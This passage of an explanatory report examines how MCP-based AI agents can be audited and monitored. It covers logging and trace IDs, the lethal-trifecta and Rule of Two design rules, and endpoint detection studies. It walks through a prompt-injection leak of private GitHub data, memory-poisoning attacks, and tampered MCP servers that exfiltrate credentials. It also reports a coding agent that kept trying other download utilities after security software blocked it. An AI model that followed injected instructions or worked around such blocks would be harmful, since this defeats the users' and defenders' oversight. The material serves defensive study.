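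Approval fatigue makes these controls less reliable. Users who must confirm many harmless calls may start to accept them without reading, or turn the prompts off. Invariant Labs claims that many users choose "Always Allow" but gives no measured rate, and DevClass reports this as the researchers' suspicion. The concern is plausible, but this evidence doesn't show how often users would overlook a harmful call.

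### How far a client can trust a "read-only" label

One way to reduce the number of prompts is to ask only about risky calls. For this, the client needs to know what each tool does. MCP servers can attach four optional hints, which tell the client whether a tool:

- only reads (`readOnlyHint`);
- may destroy something (`destructiveHint`);
- can safely run twice with the same arguments (`idempotentHint`);
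- deals with outside parties or content (`openWorldHint`).

If the developer leaves out the hints, the defaults describe the riskiest kind of tool, one that writes, may destroy data, is unsafe to repeat and reaches the outside world. Clients vary in how strictly they apply these defaults.

Clients must distrust these hints by default, because a dishonest developer could give a read-only label to a tool that deletes files. During the original review, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked how a client could use information it can't trust. As a compromise, each client decides how much to trust a hint based on what it knows about the server, so a company might reasonably rely on labels from its own internal server. In practice, most clients treat the user's decision to install a server as sufficient reason to trust it, according to the Model Context Protocol post.

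Even accurate labels could have made the GitHub leak easier. Reading the issue and the private files are both read-only operations, so a client might approve them automatically. Opening a pull request only adds content, and the post advises developers to label such tools as non-destructive. A client that requests approval only for destructive calls would therefore allow the whole sequence. It would also skip the prompt about the private repository, which gave the user the best chance of noticing a problem.

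The outside-world hint is more useful here because a client could use it to treat the contents of an issue as untrusted and apply stricter rules afterwards. GitHub and OpenAI employees have proposed further labels for trust and sensitivity, but the proposal was still a draft in March 2026. The Model Context Protocol's interest group for tool labels lists whether a tool's responses should carry labels as an open question. The question matters because the same tool can return a public README or a salary.

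### The OX Security dispute

User approval was also central to a public dispute over who is responsible for MCP's security. In April 2026 the company OX Security criticised the protocol for how hosts start local servers. A host's configuration contains a command for each local server, and the host runs that command on the user's computer, so anyone who can change the configuration can make the host run a different command. Anthropic replied that the user had to approve the change.

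Both sides have a reasonable case. This part of MCP is meant to start programs the user has chosen, and a host can't offer local servers without running a program. But many users can't judge whether a long command is safe, and if the protocol's developers leave protection to each application, an application with weak safeguards can expose its users.

MCP's security guidance gives much of the responsibility to the developers of client applications. A client that offers one-click setup of local servers must show the complete command, warn that it could be dangerous and get explicit approval before running it. The guidance also recommends, but does not require, running the server in a restricted environment. This restriction would help a user who approves the wrong command, so it answers OX Security's criticism better than approval alone.

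However, this dispute was about command execution, not harmful sequences of valid calls. Even a perfect fix for command execution would not have prevented the GitHub leak, because the agent called the tools of a genuine server and nobody had to change the command that started that server.

### Withholding a combination of powers

The programmer Simon Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for three powers that together allow data theft: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. A prompt injection in the untrusted content can make the agent read private data and send it to an attacker. Willison applied the term to the Invariant Labs test, in which GitHub's server supplied all three.

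The powers can also come from different sources. Model Context Protocol's post on labels describes a demonstration that combined a malicious calendar entry, a calendar server and a tool that runs code on the user's computer. The post treats risk as a property of the session because adding one server can make another more dangerous.

Removing any one power blocks this kind of theft. An agent with no untrusted content can read private files and send email. An agent with no private data can browse the web and post what it finds. An agent with no outside communication can compare private files with web pages that somebody has already downloaded for it. (A live web request would be a form of outside communication, as its address can contain data.)

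Meta's "Agents Rule of Two", published in October 2025, turns a similar idea into a design rule. Within a session, an agent should have no more than two of these three properties unless a person supervises it or there is another reliable check:

- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It changes something or communicates externally.

The third property in Meta's rule is broader than its counterpart in Willison's lethal trifecta, which makes the rule relevant to sabotage as well as theft. For example, an agent that reads strangers' messages and can delete private files, but can't communicate externally, has only two parts of the trifecta. Under Meta's rule, deleting files counts as the third property, so the agent has all three and needs supervision.

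MCP scopes can't express "any two of these three", because each server grants its own permissions separately. The person who configures the host has to apply the rule by choosing which servers to connect and how much access each token gives, while also counting the host's built-in tools. A later request for more scope can add the third power and break the rule during a session.

The rule has two gaps. First, it is aimed at prompt injection, so it can miss harm from other causes. In the document example, the agent can read and delete private files, but its instructions come from the user's own account. If the system trusts that account, the agent has only two of the properties and the rule allows it to continue. The same applies if the agent deletes the document by mistake. Second, two properties can be enough for harm. An agent with no access to private data could still follow an injected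 instruction and damage a public project.

Splitting the work between sessions also needs care. One agent could read public issues without access to private files, and a second could work on the private code. But if the second agent receives the first agent's summary, that summary may include an injected instruction. The second agent would then have untrusted input even though it never opened the original issue.

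## Can a harmful sequence be reconstructed from MCP logs?

An investigator can reconstruct a harmful sequence that permissions allowed, such as the GitHub leak, if the host kept a full log or if the servers involved recorded a shared identifier with each call. MCP doesn't guarantee that these records exist.

### What the Logging feature does

An audit record is a lasting account of who called which tool, when, and with what result. MCP's Logging feature lets a server send diagnostic messages to the client while handling a request. Model Context Protocol's *Logging* (2026) gives an example in which a server reports that it could not connect to a database and includes the database's address. Each message has one of eight severity levels, from "debug" to "emergency".

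These messages would make a poor audit record. A server may send them only if the client asked for them in that request, and even then it doesn't have to. The client may discard them. They must not contain personal identifying information, so a server can't use them to name the user. The server's developer decides what they contain, so a dishonest developer could make the server report one action and perform another.

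The July 2026 revision deprecated Logging, so it still works but developers should not add it to new software. It will remain for at least twelve months, and the Model Context Protocol's documentation for PHP developers gives 28 July 2027 as the earliest removal date. Local servers should now write their diagnostics to `stderr`, the usual output stream for errors. For structured records, the specification recommends OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what programs do and connecting the records of different programs. *MCP 2026-07-28* (Jaiswal, 2026) describes protocol-level logging as redundant next to such tools, so investigators lose little from the change.

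### What the specification asks for

The specification recommends that clients log tool usage for audit, but it doesn't define the log's fields, format, retention period or protection against later changes. A host could follow the recommendation by storing only tool names and times, or by storing the whole conversation.

The recommendation to log calls also applies only to clients. Servers must validate inputs, control access, limit the rate of calls and sanitise outputs, but the same rules don't include logging (Model Context Protocol). A company that needs a server-side record therefore has to get it from the server's operator.

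### What the old session identifier covered

Until July 2026, a remote server could issue an identifier when a client first connected, and the client repeated it in the `Mcp-Session-Id` header of later requests. *Migrate Sessions to Stateless Requests with MCP 2026-07-28* (Vaswani, 2026) explains that the opening exchange of messages was mandatory but the identifier was optional.

Each server issued its own identifier, so the identifiers did not connect calls to separate servers. Local servers that used standard input and output had none. A gateway that presented several servers to the client as one could have used a single identifier for all of them, but this would still have left out local servers and the host's built-in tools.

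Even at one server, the identifier was an unreliable guide to what belonged to one task. Alexander (2026), in *Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles*, the proposal that removed MCP protocol sessions, describes how differently clients used them:

- ChatGPT started a new one for every tool call.
- Most desktop applications and code editors started one at launch and kept it until they closed.
- Web clients typically started one for each page load.

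With the first kind of client, the two GitHub calls in the leak would have had different identifiers, while with the second they would have shared one identifier with the calls from every other conversation since the application started.

Removing sessions makes it harder for server operators to trace calls. A team at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, first ran its MCP server without sessions. The server worked well, but the team could not track which clients were making which calls, so it started using session identifiers for analytics (Agentic AI Foundation). Alexander advises operators in this position to group calls by authenticated user or by an identifier attached to each request. Grouping by user is easy, but it merges all of a person's tasks.

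Probably few servers are affected. In a random sample of 1,000 open-source MCP servers, 90.0% did not refer to the session identifier in their own code. This is a rough estimate because a language model classified the servers and the sample contained no private company software. Servers that depend on sessions can stay on an older version of the protocol until their developers adapt them, so investigators will find both kinds of log for some time.

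Some calls still include a useful identifier in their arguments. For example, GitHub numbers each new pull request, and the agent has to supply that number to update or merge the request. An investigator could use the number to find every later change to the pull request that leaked the private file. The number would not lead back to the file itself, because the agent read the file before the pull request existed.

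### The GitHub leak as log lines

Suppose the private file in the GitHub leak is on a separate document server, and both operators log each call's time, account, tool and main arguments. The user, Maria, has two conversations open with her agent. One produces the leak, and in the other she asks about lunch. The logs, invented for illustration, contain these lines:

```text
GitHub server, account maria-dev
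10:02:11  read_issue           repo=public-app  issue=12
10:02:19  create_pull_request  repo=public-app

Document server, account m.lopez@example.com
10:02:14  read_file            path=/private/salary.txt
10:02:16  read_file            path=/shared/lunch-menu.txt
```

Neither log looks unusual on its own. An investigator who obtains both must first establish that the two accounts belong to the same person and that the servers' clocks agree. The timestamps then suggest that the agent may have read a file between the issue and the pull request, but two files fit that timing, and the agent could have read neither for that task.

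A shared trace identifier removes this ambiguity. Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) reserves a field called `traceparent` in the `_meta` part of each request, in a format defined by the web standards body W3C. The value has four parts, separated by hyphens: the format's version, a trace ID for the whole piece of work, an ID for the operation that sent this request, and a pair of characters for flags. If Maria's host uses one trace ID per task and both servers record it, the logs look like this:

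```text
GitHub server, account maria-dev
10:02:11  read_issue           repo=public-app  issue=12
          traceparent=00-0af7651916cd43dd8448eb211c80319c-00f067aa0ba902b7-01
10:02:19  create_pull_request  repo=public-app
          traceparent=00-0af7651916cd43dd8448eb211c80319c-5c1d8e7740b2a963-01

Document server, account m.lopez@example.com
10:02:14  read_file            path=/private/salary.txt
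          traceparent=00-0af7651916cd43dd8448eb211c80319c-b7ad6b7169203331-01
10:02:16  read_file            path=/shared/lunch-menu.txt
          traceparent=00-9e2c4417d05fa8b3617c0b52ee84d1f6-3f80a5d912c67be4-01
```

The salary file has the same trace ID as the issue and the pull request, and the lunch menu has a different one. The investigator therefore knows that the agent read a public issue, opened a private file and then created a public pull request in one task. This justifies a closer look but doesn't prove a leak, because the pull request might contain only a bug fix.

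| Question | No shared identifier | With a trace ID | With a trace ID and full content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which calls did each server receive? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Which file did the agent read during the pull-request task? | A guess from the times | Yes | Yes |
| Did text from the file end up in the pull request? | No | No | Usually, by comparing the two texts |
| Did the user ask for this? | No | No | Only if the host also recorded the user's request |

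Comparing the texts is easy if the agent copied a sentence word for word and harder if it paraphrased. A match doesn't prove copying, since Maria might have dictated the same sentence herself.

### What trace identifiers depend on

All of this requires the host to cooperate, because `traceparent` is optional and the client fills it in. Some implementations, including the C# development kit, already sent trace identifiers this way, and the proposal standardized the field names across products (Model Context Protocol). If one developer used `traceparent` and another added a prefix to it, their records would no longer link up.

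A development kit can also support the identifier without anyone recording it. The Ruby kit passes the trace fields through unchanged, but each server's developer has to connect them to a tracing system (Model Context Protocol).

The host's developers also decide how much work one trace covers. If they start a new trace for each user message, a long task will be split across several traces. The three requests in the document example would then have three trace IDs, and an investigator would need an ID for the whole conversation to connect them.

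A trace ID is also weak evidence when a malicious user runs the host, since MCP cannot verify that the client used the same ID throughout a task. A server's operator can record the ID but should treat it as a claim by the client.

### The fields a usable record needs

A record that could support an investigation of either example needs at least these fields:

| Field | What it is for | Main difficulty |
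|---|---|---|
| User and agent identity | Establishing whose permissions the agent used, and which agent acted | Several agents may use one account |
| Task | Comparing the actions with the user's request | MCP requests don't include the user's request |
| Trace identifier | Joining records from different servers | Optional, and chosen by the client |
| Server and tool | Identifying what the agent called | Two servers can both have a tool named `search` |
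| Arguments | Identifying the file, recipient or text involved | They may contain private data |
| Response | Finding what the model read, including any injected instruction | It may be long and private |
| Version of the tool description | Recovering what the model was told about the tool at that time | Tool definitions have no version number |
| Origin of the data | Distinguishing a stranger's text from a private file | MCP has no standard label for this |

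The access token is the best source for the user's identity. Requests can also include the client's name and version, and responses can include the server's, but the sender supplies these details and MCP does not verify them. Under the specification, they are meant for display, logging and debugging, and should not be used for security decisions.

Identifying the agent takes an extra step because the token may identify only the user. *Observability*, a Kube Agentic Networking proposal for agents on the Kubernetes computing platform, proposes sending a user ID and an agent ID with each request in `baggage`, another trace field that MCP reserves.

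A server can change a tool's description after the user connects, so the recorder needs to track versions. It can store each new description once and attach a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the text, to every call. If the description had changed an hour before the leak, the hashes on calls before and after the change would differ.

The origin of data is the hardest field to fill. MCP lets servers annotate content with its intended audience, priority and last-modified time, but not with who wrote it or whether it is confidential. A host could label the content by server and file path, but once the model paraphrases the text, the host can't be sure which server response it came from.

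Three details of MCP can also confuse someone who reads the log later:

- The `id` of a request only has to differ from those of the sender's other unanswered requests. It can occur again later, so it can't serve as a permanent key.
- One action can produce two entries. If a server asks for confirmation, or the connection breaks before the response arrives, the client sends the call again under a new `id`. The log must include the outcome of each attempt to show whether the agent deleted one file or two.
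- A server that supports the Tasks extension, which handles slow operations, can answer a call with a reference number and deliver the result later. A recorder that stores only the first answer would miss the data.

### Host, gateway or server?

The host is the best place to keep a complete record because it has the user's request and the model's messages, and it runs the built-in tools. If Maria's agent had opened the salary file with a built-in reader, the document server would have received no call. The two GitHub calls would still share a trace ID, but the trace would not show that the agent had read the private file between them. Only the host's log would record that step, although system-call records could show that a process had opened the file.

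A host's log is also the easiest to lose or falsify, because it often sits on the user's computer. In the espionage campaign Anthropic reported, the attackers ran the host themselves. A company can reduce this problem for its staff by having the host send its records to a separate system as the agent works. The host still can't record what a server did internally.

A gateway can combine calls to several remote servers in one log outside the user's computer. In Maria's case, it could have recorded all three calls of the leak if both connections went through it. It would miss calls to local servers, built-in tools and any remote server the agent reached directly.

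The July 2026 revision makes basic gateway logging easier by requiring HTTP headers for the method (such as `tools/call`) and the tool's name. Servers reject requests whose headers don't match the body (Kearns, 2026, *MCP in production*), so a gateway can rely on the headers without opening the message. But MCP's trace field is in the body, so a gateway that reads only headers would record `read_file` followed by `create_pull_request` without the identifier that connects them, unless the client also sends that identifier as a header.

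Tool names and counts can still reveal some problems. Kearns describes an automated GitHub workflow that only had to scan local file changes, yet its agent called a repository search tool 342 times in one run. These unnecessary calls made up 58% of all tool calls, and such a total stands out in any log. The GitHub leak took three steps with tools that the agent had good reason to use, so counting calls would not have exposed it.

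A server's log covers less of the session than the other two, but it can provide evidence they can't. It can record which account's token the server accepted and which records the server actually changed or returned. An attacker who compromises a user's host would also have to compromise the server to alter this evidence. The strongest arrangement therefore combines the host's log with the servers' logs, matched by trace ID. This may be difficult for a company when an outside firm runs the server, because that firm controls the log and who may read it.

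### What OpenTelemetry records

OpenTelemetry publishes conventions for naming the fields in such logs. The basic unit is a span, a record of one operation with a start and an end. Spans with the same trace ID form a trace. A session could have a span for each model call and each tool call. The conventions also define a conversation ID, which could connect the three deletion requests in the document example. According to OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, software should record this ID when it is readily available.

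OpenTelemetry's conventions for AI are still unfinished. The project added MCP to them in version 1.39 (Greptime, 2026). *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that the project moved its AI and MCP conventions to a separate repository in June 2026, and that by 21 August the repository had no official release and still listed their status as "Development".

Products also use different names for the same log fields. TruLens, a tool for evaluating AI applications, has its own fields for MCP calls. They include the server's name, the tool description, the arguments and the output, which covers much of the table above. They don't include the user's identity or the origin of the data. An organisation that collects logs from several products may have to translate the field names before it can search the logs together.

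OpenTelemetry's conventions leave out most content by default. A standard record of a model call can include the model's name, the conversation ID and the amount of text processed. The user's messages, the model's messages and the tool definitions are "opt-in", so they are recorded only if someone turns them on. OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* describes the full text of tool calls and results as opt-in too. A company that installs standard tracing and keeps the default settings may know after a leak which tools the agent used but not what the agent sent.

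### The cost of keeping the content

The default is reasonable because messages are likely to contain personal data, as OpenTelemetry warns. A full record of the GitHub leak would include Maria's salary and her plan to move, and everyone with access to the logs could read them. The record would help the investigator, but it would also give an attacker another place to look for private data.

Content also takes up far more space than metadata, especially if the recorder stores duplicates. A host normally resends the whole conversation to the model at each step. If a session has 20 model calls that each add the same amount of text, a recorder that saves every full input stores the first piece 20 times, the second 19 times, and so on, for a total of 210 pieces instead of 20. Tool definitions add to this. According to Kearns, a GitHub server with 40 tools contributed 10 to 15 kilobytes of definitions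 per turn, or 200 to 300 kilobytes over 20 turns. The recorder can avoid nearly all of this duplication by storing each message and definition once and referring to it in later steps.

Privacy is harder to solve. A company could keep only hashes of the content, which would show if the agent had sent an entire file unchanged. But a hash of the file would not match a pull request that quoted one sentence from it. OpenTelemetry allows software to filter or shorten messages, which saves space and may remove secrets, but could also remove the injected instruction that explains the whole sequence.

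Another compromise is to record content only for risky calls, such as those that delete data or send it outside. This would preserve the text of the pull request that leaked the data, but not the issue that caused the leak or the private file the data came from. The agent read both before anything had marked the session as suspicious. For an agent with access to sensitive data, a safer choice is to record all content, encrypt it, keep it for a limited time, and let only a few investigators read it. Metadata can stay in the ordinary logs for longer.

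The company also has to turn off sampling for these records. Tracing systems often keep only a fraction of traces to save money. This works well for finding slow tools, because the same delay tends to recur, but a leak may happen only once, in a session whose trace the system discarded.

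## What do endpoint security tools see when an agent acts?

Endpoint detection software keeps its own record of processes, files and network connections, so an investigator can use it even if the agent's host kept a poor log or an attacker tampered with that log. But many tool calls run on somebody else's computer, which the software doesn't monitor.

### How endpoint detection connects events

Endpoint software records system calls, such as requests to open a file or contact a server, and the process that made each one. On Linux, many tools collect this data through eBPF, which lets small, safety-checked programs run inside the kernel, the core of the operating system. According to *A Graph-Based Approach for Mapping Kernel-Level Telemetry to MITRE ATT&CK* (2026), kernel records are harder for attackers to evade or manipulate than ordinary program logs. eBPF can also discard irrelevant events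 early, which reduces the overhead of collecting them.

The software then links the events. Every process has a parent, the process that started it, so the records form a tree. In this invented example, an agent runs a script that reads a password file and contacts an outside address:

```text
agent
└─ shell
   └─ python
      ├─ opens        /home/maria/passwords.txt
      └─ connects to  203.0.113.42
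```

The tree connects the file to the address through one process, and connects that process to the agent.

Endpoint software can also connect events over time. Sophos, which sells such software, describes "silent" rules in its post *When AI agents look like attackers*. These rules block nothing but mark activity for tracking and grouping. King and colleagues list several research detectors that join processes and files into a graph to catch slow intrusions. The harder problems are that the important events may not happen on the computer at all, and that the software may not be able to distinguish an agent's ordinary work from an attack.

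### What a remote tool call leaves on the machine

If the agent in the GitHub leak used GitHub's remote MCP server, all three steps took place on GitHub's computers. Endpoint software on the user's computer can usually record which process opened the encrypted connection to GitHub, the address, the time and the amount of data, but not the tool names or the text. If the agent had just read three bug reports instead, the record would look much the same. Encryption also hides the HTTP headers that have carried tool names since July 2026. A gateway can read them only because the client's encrypted connection ends there.

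Endpoint software records a little more when GitHub's server runs locally. It logs the host starting the server's process, and the two exchange unencrypted messages over standard input and output. A sensor that stores the data in each write could capture part of these messages. But the server still contacts GitHub over an encrypted connection, and the private files remain on GitHub.

Endpoint security tools have the best chance of detecting a leak when the private file is on the user's own disk. If the agent opens `salary.txt` with its built-in reader and then posts the text to GitHub, the tools can record the file's path and the later connection. But if the agent's model runs in the cloud, a rule that raises an alarm whenever a process reads a private file and then sends data outside would fire on a large share of ordinary sessions. Whatever the agent reads is added to the conversation,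 which the host sends to the model's provider at each step.

Some monitoring tools can read encrypted traffic. *AgentSight* (2025) uses eBPF to intercept this traffic and record system calls, so an analyst can compare what the agent intended with what it did. The tool therefore captures much of what a full host log would contain. It also creates the same privacy problem as a full log, because it holds private data such as the user's salary.

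The document example leaves a fuller record if the files are on a local disk. Endpoint software can record the creation of the ZIP archive, the deletion of the patent application and the deletion of all ZIP archives, including every file path. But an ordinary clean-up leaves a similar record unless the record also shows that one archive held the last copy. If the files are in cloud storage and the agent deletes them through a remote server, the computer again records only a connection.

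### Coding agents that set off alarms

Sophos examined seven days of data from its Windows software in June 2026 to see which detection rules coding agents trigger. The agents included Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and the code editor Cursor. Sophos grouped the rules by attackers' tactics and counted computers rather than events, so one busy machine could not dominate the result.

| Type of rule | Largest categories |
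|---|---|
| Blocking | Credential access 56.2%, execution 28.8% |
| Silent | Evasion 38.5%, command and control 34.0%, execution 11.1% |

Credential access means obtaining stored passwords or keys, and execution means running code in ways that attackers favour. One rule, which fires when a process decrypts the login data stored in a browser, accounted for 42.6% of the credential-access blocks. GStack, a popular set of extra skills for coding agents, decrypts this data to automate a browser. Sophos considers the activity almost certainly benign, but still thinks the rule should have fired.

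In another case, Codex tried to download a genuine Python installer using a built-in Windows utility that attackers often abuse. When Sophos's software blocked the download, the agent tried several variations and, about ten minutes after its first attempt, switched to a second utility, which the software also blocked. Security analysts used to treat this persistence as a sign of a human intruder, since a simple malicious script doesn't look for another method when one fails, but harmless agents now routinely do.

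The percentages describe only the alarms. They don't show how often an agent triggers one, because Sophos doesn't report the number of computers or agent sessions. The data also cover only one week, one company's customers and one operating system. Sophos calls the analysis a "first-pass, short signal dump" but also says the trend is clear, which one week of data can't establish. Some of the alarms may also have been justified. For example, Cursor wrote a script to the Windows startup folder, and Sophos couldn't determine its purpose.

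These false alarms matter because defenders now depend on rules about behaviour. The Hacker News, reporting on the Sophos data, cites the security company CrowdStrike's finding that 82% of its detections in 2025 involved no malware. Attackers used valid passwords and trusted tools instead, so there was often no malicious file to find.

Security teams could relax the noisiest rules for commands that a known agent has started, as The Hacker News suggests, while keeping the rules that protect credentials. This would reduce alarms, but the relaxed rules would also apply to an agent that follows an injected instruction, because it runs under the same parent process as one that follows its user.

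Rules work better if the agent has a narrow job. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) describes agents that run in sandboxes, restricted environments on a server. If an administrator knows that a sandbox should contain no access token, they can set Tetragon, an eBPF tool, to terminate any process that tries to open one. An administrator can rule out much less on a developer's laptop, because the agent may have a good reason to open almost any file.

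The agents in the Sophos cases did things that looked dangerous, apparently for harmless reasons. The agent in the GitHub leak, however, caused damage through actions that looked harmless, and none of the rules that Sophos describes would obviously have applied to them.

### Knowing who changed a file is not enough

An agent that keeps a memory file needs permission to update it, and an attacker who controls the agent can use that permission to plant a false memory. In *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents*, Chen, Denis and colleagues (2026) tested whether detectors on the agent's computer can tell malicious updates from normal ones. They collected 55 attack runs, in which a compromised agent changed its own memory, instructions or configuration, and 60 normal runs.

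| Detector | Method | Attacks flagged | Normal runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE | Compares files before and after | 52 of 55 | 32 of 60 |
| Falco | Applies fixed rules to system calls | 43 of 55 | 21 of 60 |
| STIDE | Looks for unfamiliar series of six system calls | 55 of 55 | 58 of 60 |
| UNICORN | Models a graph of processes and files | 35 of 41 | 35 of 47 |
| Decision tree | Learns from features of file writes | 15 of 23 | 3 of 60 |

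STIDE flagged every attack but also nearly every normal run. The decision tree raised few false alarms, but it could classify only 23 of the attacks because the others involved no file write that it could measure. The normal runs came from only 20 scenarios, so the rates are rough.

The detectors failed even though information about who had done what was available. Chen and colleagues compared 21 attacks with 21 matching normal runs, and in all 42 runs they could identify the changed file and trace the change to the agent. In 13 of the attacks, the malicious text came from a file, and the records linked reading that file to the change in 12 of them. The records showed the same link in all 13 matching normal runs. In the other eight attacks, the text arrived in a user's message or over the network, so there was no file read to link.

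Like per-call checks, a detector cannot distinguish a malicious update from a legitimate one if they look identical in the data it receives. Chen and colleagues suggest adding context, such as the agent's current task or whether it is supposed to be updating its memory at that moment. They did not test whether this would be enough.

### The ACE study

In September 2026, King and colleagues tested whether detectors do better when they learn from examples and combine the computer's records with the application's. Their dataset, Agent Cross-Layer Evidence (ACE), provides the most detailed comparison of the two kinds of record. It contains 4,047 sessions and 17 threat models, each describing how an attack reaches the agent and, in most cases, one kind of harm it does.

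In every session, Claude Code ran Claude Haiku 4.5 in a new container. The researchers recorded each session's system calls, tool lists and a transcript of the agent's messages and tool calls. About half of the sessions belong to the part of the study on MCP servers, for which the researchers wrote malicious changes to the code of 31 real servers. In the rest, the attack could arrive through a file, a web page, the agent's memory, a retrieved document or the user's request.

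The researchers counted an attack only if the records showed its effect. This left 1,358 attacks and 2,293 other sessions, including 1,002 in which they had planted an attack that the agent never triggered. They excluded another 396 sessions as ambiguous.

The researchers grouped the attacks into seven families. In the main test, they trained each detector on six families and tested it on the seventh, holding out each family in turn. This is closer to real use, where the next attack may be of a new kind. They measured the results by AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen attack higher than a randomly chosen harmless case. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

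| Detector | Application records | System calls | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falco's default rules | – | 0.572 | – |
| XGBoost, which combines many decision trees | 0.703 | 0.750 | 0.850 |
| Qwen3-235B, a language model given labelled examples | 0.705 | 0.775 | 0.829 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller language model trained for the task | 0.722 | 0.882 | 0.920 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained in the same way | 0.688 | 0.922 | 0.791 |

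System calls alone gave every trained detector in the table useful evidence. Adding them to the application records improved the results of all ten detectors in the full study, and seven of the ten did better with both records than with either one alone. Llama-3.1-8B was the clearest exception. King and colleagues think it learned details of the application text that did not carry over to new attacks.

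Attacks were much harder to detect when they came from a family the model had not been trained on. With both records, XGBoost scored 0.988 when trained on every family and 0.850 when the tested family was left out of training.

### Falco's result

Falco is a widely used open-source program that applies rules to Linux system calls. A session counts as suspicious if any of Falco's default rules fires, and at least one fired in every ACE session, so its recall and false positive rate were both 100%. To calculate an AUROC, the researchers counted the different rules that fired in each session, which gave a near-random score of 0.572.

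The rules assume a server that does the same few things for months. Programs on such a server rarely start a shell, read a system file with account information or create a hidden file. Claude Code does all three in ordinary use. The rule for starting a shell fired in 99.3% of harmless sessions and 99.2% of attacks.

This result fairly represents Falco's default rules but not everything Falco can do. King and colleagues translated the rules to run on their own recordings and left out rules that needed data the recordings lacked. An administrator would normally switch off rules that fire constantly and write new ones. In Chen and colleagues' test, with a different agent and rule set, Falco flagged 35% of normal runs, still far too many for an analyst to investigate.

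### Is 0.922 a realistic score?

The highest score on new attack families may overstate how well Llama-3.1-8B detects them. The model received a summary of the system calls that included the outside IP addresses and the names of temporary files. For safety, the researchers had the attacks send data to addresses reserved for documentation and examples. Ordinary software has little reason to contact those addresses, so the model may have learned to recognise them instead of the attack's behaviour.

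To check how much the model depended on such details, King and colleagues replaced the addresses and file names with neutral labels and retrained it. Its score fell from 0.922 to 0.759. The replacement also removed some useful evidence, since a real detector could learn something from a genuinely suspicious address. But XGBoost, which received only counts and similar totals, scored 0.750 on system calls without ever using addresses or names. Together, the results suggest that about 0.75 is a more cautious estimate of how well a new kind of attack can be detected from the activity alone.

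A security team also can't work out from an AUROC how many alarms to expect. For the sessions with MCP servers, King and colleagues report that XGBoost caught 92.2% of attacks and wrongly flagged 3.8% of harmless sessions when it used both records. This is a favourable case, because XGBoost had trained on all the attack families. Even at that rate, a company with 10,000 harmless sessions a day would get about 380 false alarms.

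### Two attacks with opposite traces

The study also divides the attacks into 12 kinds, and two of them show why neither record is sufficient. The scores are averages over the ten trained or prompted detectors. They come from the easier test, where the detectors had examples of every kind of attack, so they aren't comparable with the scores for new families.

| Attack | Application records | System calls | Both |
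|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden exfiltration through logging | 0.586 | 0.976 | 0.970 |
| Retrieval reference injection | 0.906 | 0.703 | 0.927 |

In hidden exfiltration through logging, an MCP server with tampered code does what the agent asks, but also reads a credential and writes it to a log. Neither the read nor the write appears in the transcript, so the application record looks almost normal. But the server has to make system calls to open and write files, and those calls expose the exfiltration.

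In retrieval reference injection, a document that the agent retrieves contains text that manipulates what the agent writes. On the endpoint, this looks like any other session in which the agent reads a document and produces an answer. The evidence is in the text, so the application record is much more useful than endpoint data.

The GitHub leak is more like retrieval reference injection. GitHub's server worked correctly and read no secret files on the user's computer. An analyst would find the evidence in the text of the issue, the private files and the pull request.

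### What ACE doesn't test

The ACE results are weaker evidence about harmful sequences of valid actions than the size of the study suggests. The researchers designed two attacks that chained steps across files and the web, but the agent refused to carry them out. The only category described as multi-stage had 24 successful attacks, all through MCP servers with tampered code. Finding malicious code in a server is a more common task for endpoint software than judging whether an agent should have combined three legitimate tools.

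The figures for individual system calls point to the same problem. A typical attack looked almost exactly like a typical harmless session, and the clear differences were at the extremes:

| System calls per session | Harmless, median | Attack, median | Harmless, top 1% begins at | Attack, top 1% begins at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting a program | 7 | 7 | 63 | 23,453 |
| Opening a connection | 29 | 31 | 259 | 93,907 |
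| Opening a file | 633 | 674 | 7,652 | 235,186 |

An attack that starts thousands of programs is easy to find, but a leak that reads one extra file and sends one extra message would be hard to pick out among the 633 files that a typical harmless session opens. The detectors combine many such measurements, so they can do better than any single measurement in this table, though ACE has no data on how they would score the GitHub leak.

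Some attacks, such as a server changing only the content of its answer, leave no distinctive trace in either record. King and colleagues counted sessions with these attacks as harmless when they scored the detectors, so the AUROC figures don't include them as misses.

### Linking system events to an agent session

King and colleagues could compare the two records only because they knew which system calls belonged to which session. They ran each session in its own container and attached a recorder that followed the first process and every process it started. To check that this kept the sessions' records separate, they ran 30 sessions, three at a time, with a marker in each session's activity. None of the 8,240 recorded events appeared in the wrong session's record.

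On an ordinary computer, the process tree may not separate sessions so neatly. Suppose Maria has two conversations open in one desktop application, and both use the same local file server. When that server opens `salary.txt`, its parent process is the application in either case, so the tree doesn't show which conversation led to the access. The study leaves out desktop applications, code editors and long-running agents, as well as the finer-grained problem of matching system calls to individual tool calls.

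An application could supply an identifier that links its actions to the system calls they cause. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (2026) describes a system that uses this method to detect malicious machine-learning models. The application writes an identifier into memory it shares with an eBPF program in the kernel, and the eBPF program attaches it to each system call from the same thread. If an agent's host did this with its MCP trace ID, an investigator could match a tool call to the files it opened. However, the paper applies the method to models rather than agents, and an agent's host would have to pass the identifier on whenever it handed work to another process. The method also relies on the host to supply the correct identifier, which weakens one of the main advantages of endpoint records.

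The ACE sessions also differed from everyday use in length, since half of them lasted less than nine seconds and a coding agent may work for hours. The detectors judged each session after it had finished, which helps an investigation but is too late to prevent a leak.

Nearly all the evidence also comes from one agent. King and colleagues recorded another 592 sessions with Devstral 2, a Mistral model, in simpler agent software. Three of the four detectors still worked fairly well, with average scores between 0.842 and 0.998. The fourth, TabPFN, fell to 0.662. It had relied on the number of temporary files, which Claude Code always creates and the other software often did not. The detectors had trained on the same attack families, so nobody has yet tested them on a new agent and a new kind of attack together. A company that updates or replaces its agent may therefore have to retrain its detector,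 even if the attacks stay the same.

### Which harmful sequences leave a trace?

The answer depends mainly on where the steps take place and whether they require activity that the user's task does not. The last column is a judgement based on the studies above, not a measured detection rate.

| Harmful sequence | What the agent's computer records | Would it stand out? |
|---|---|---|
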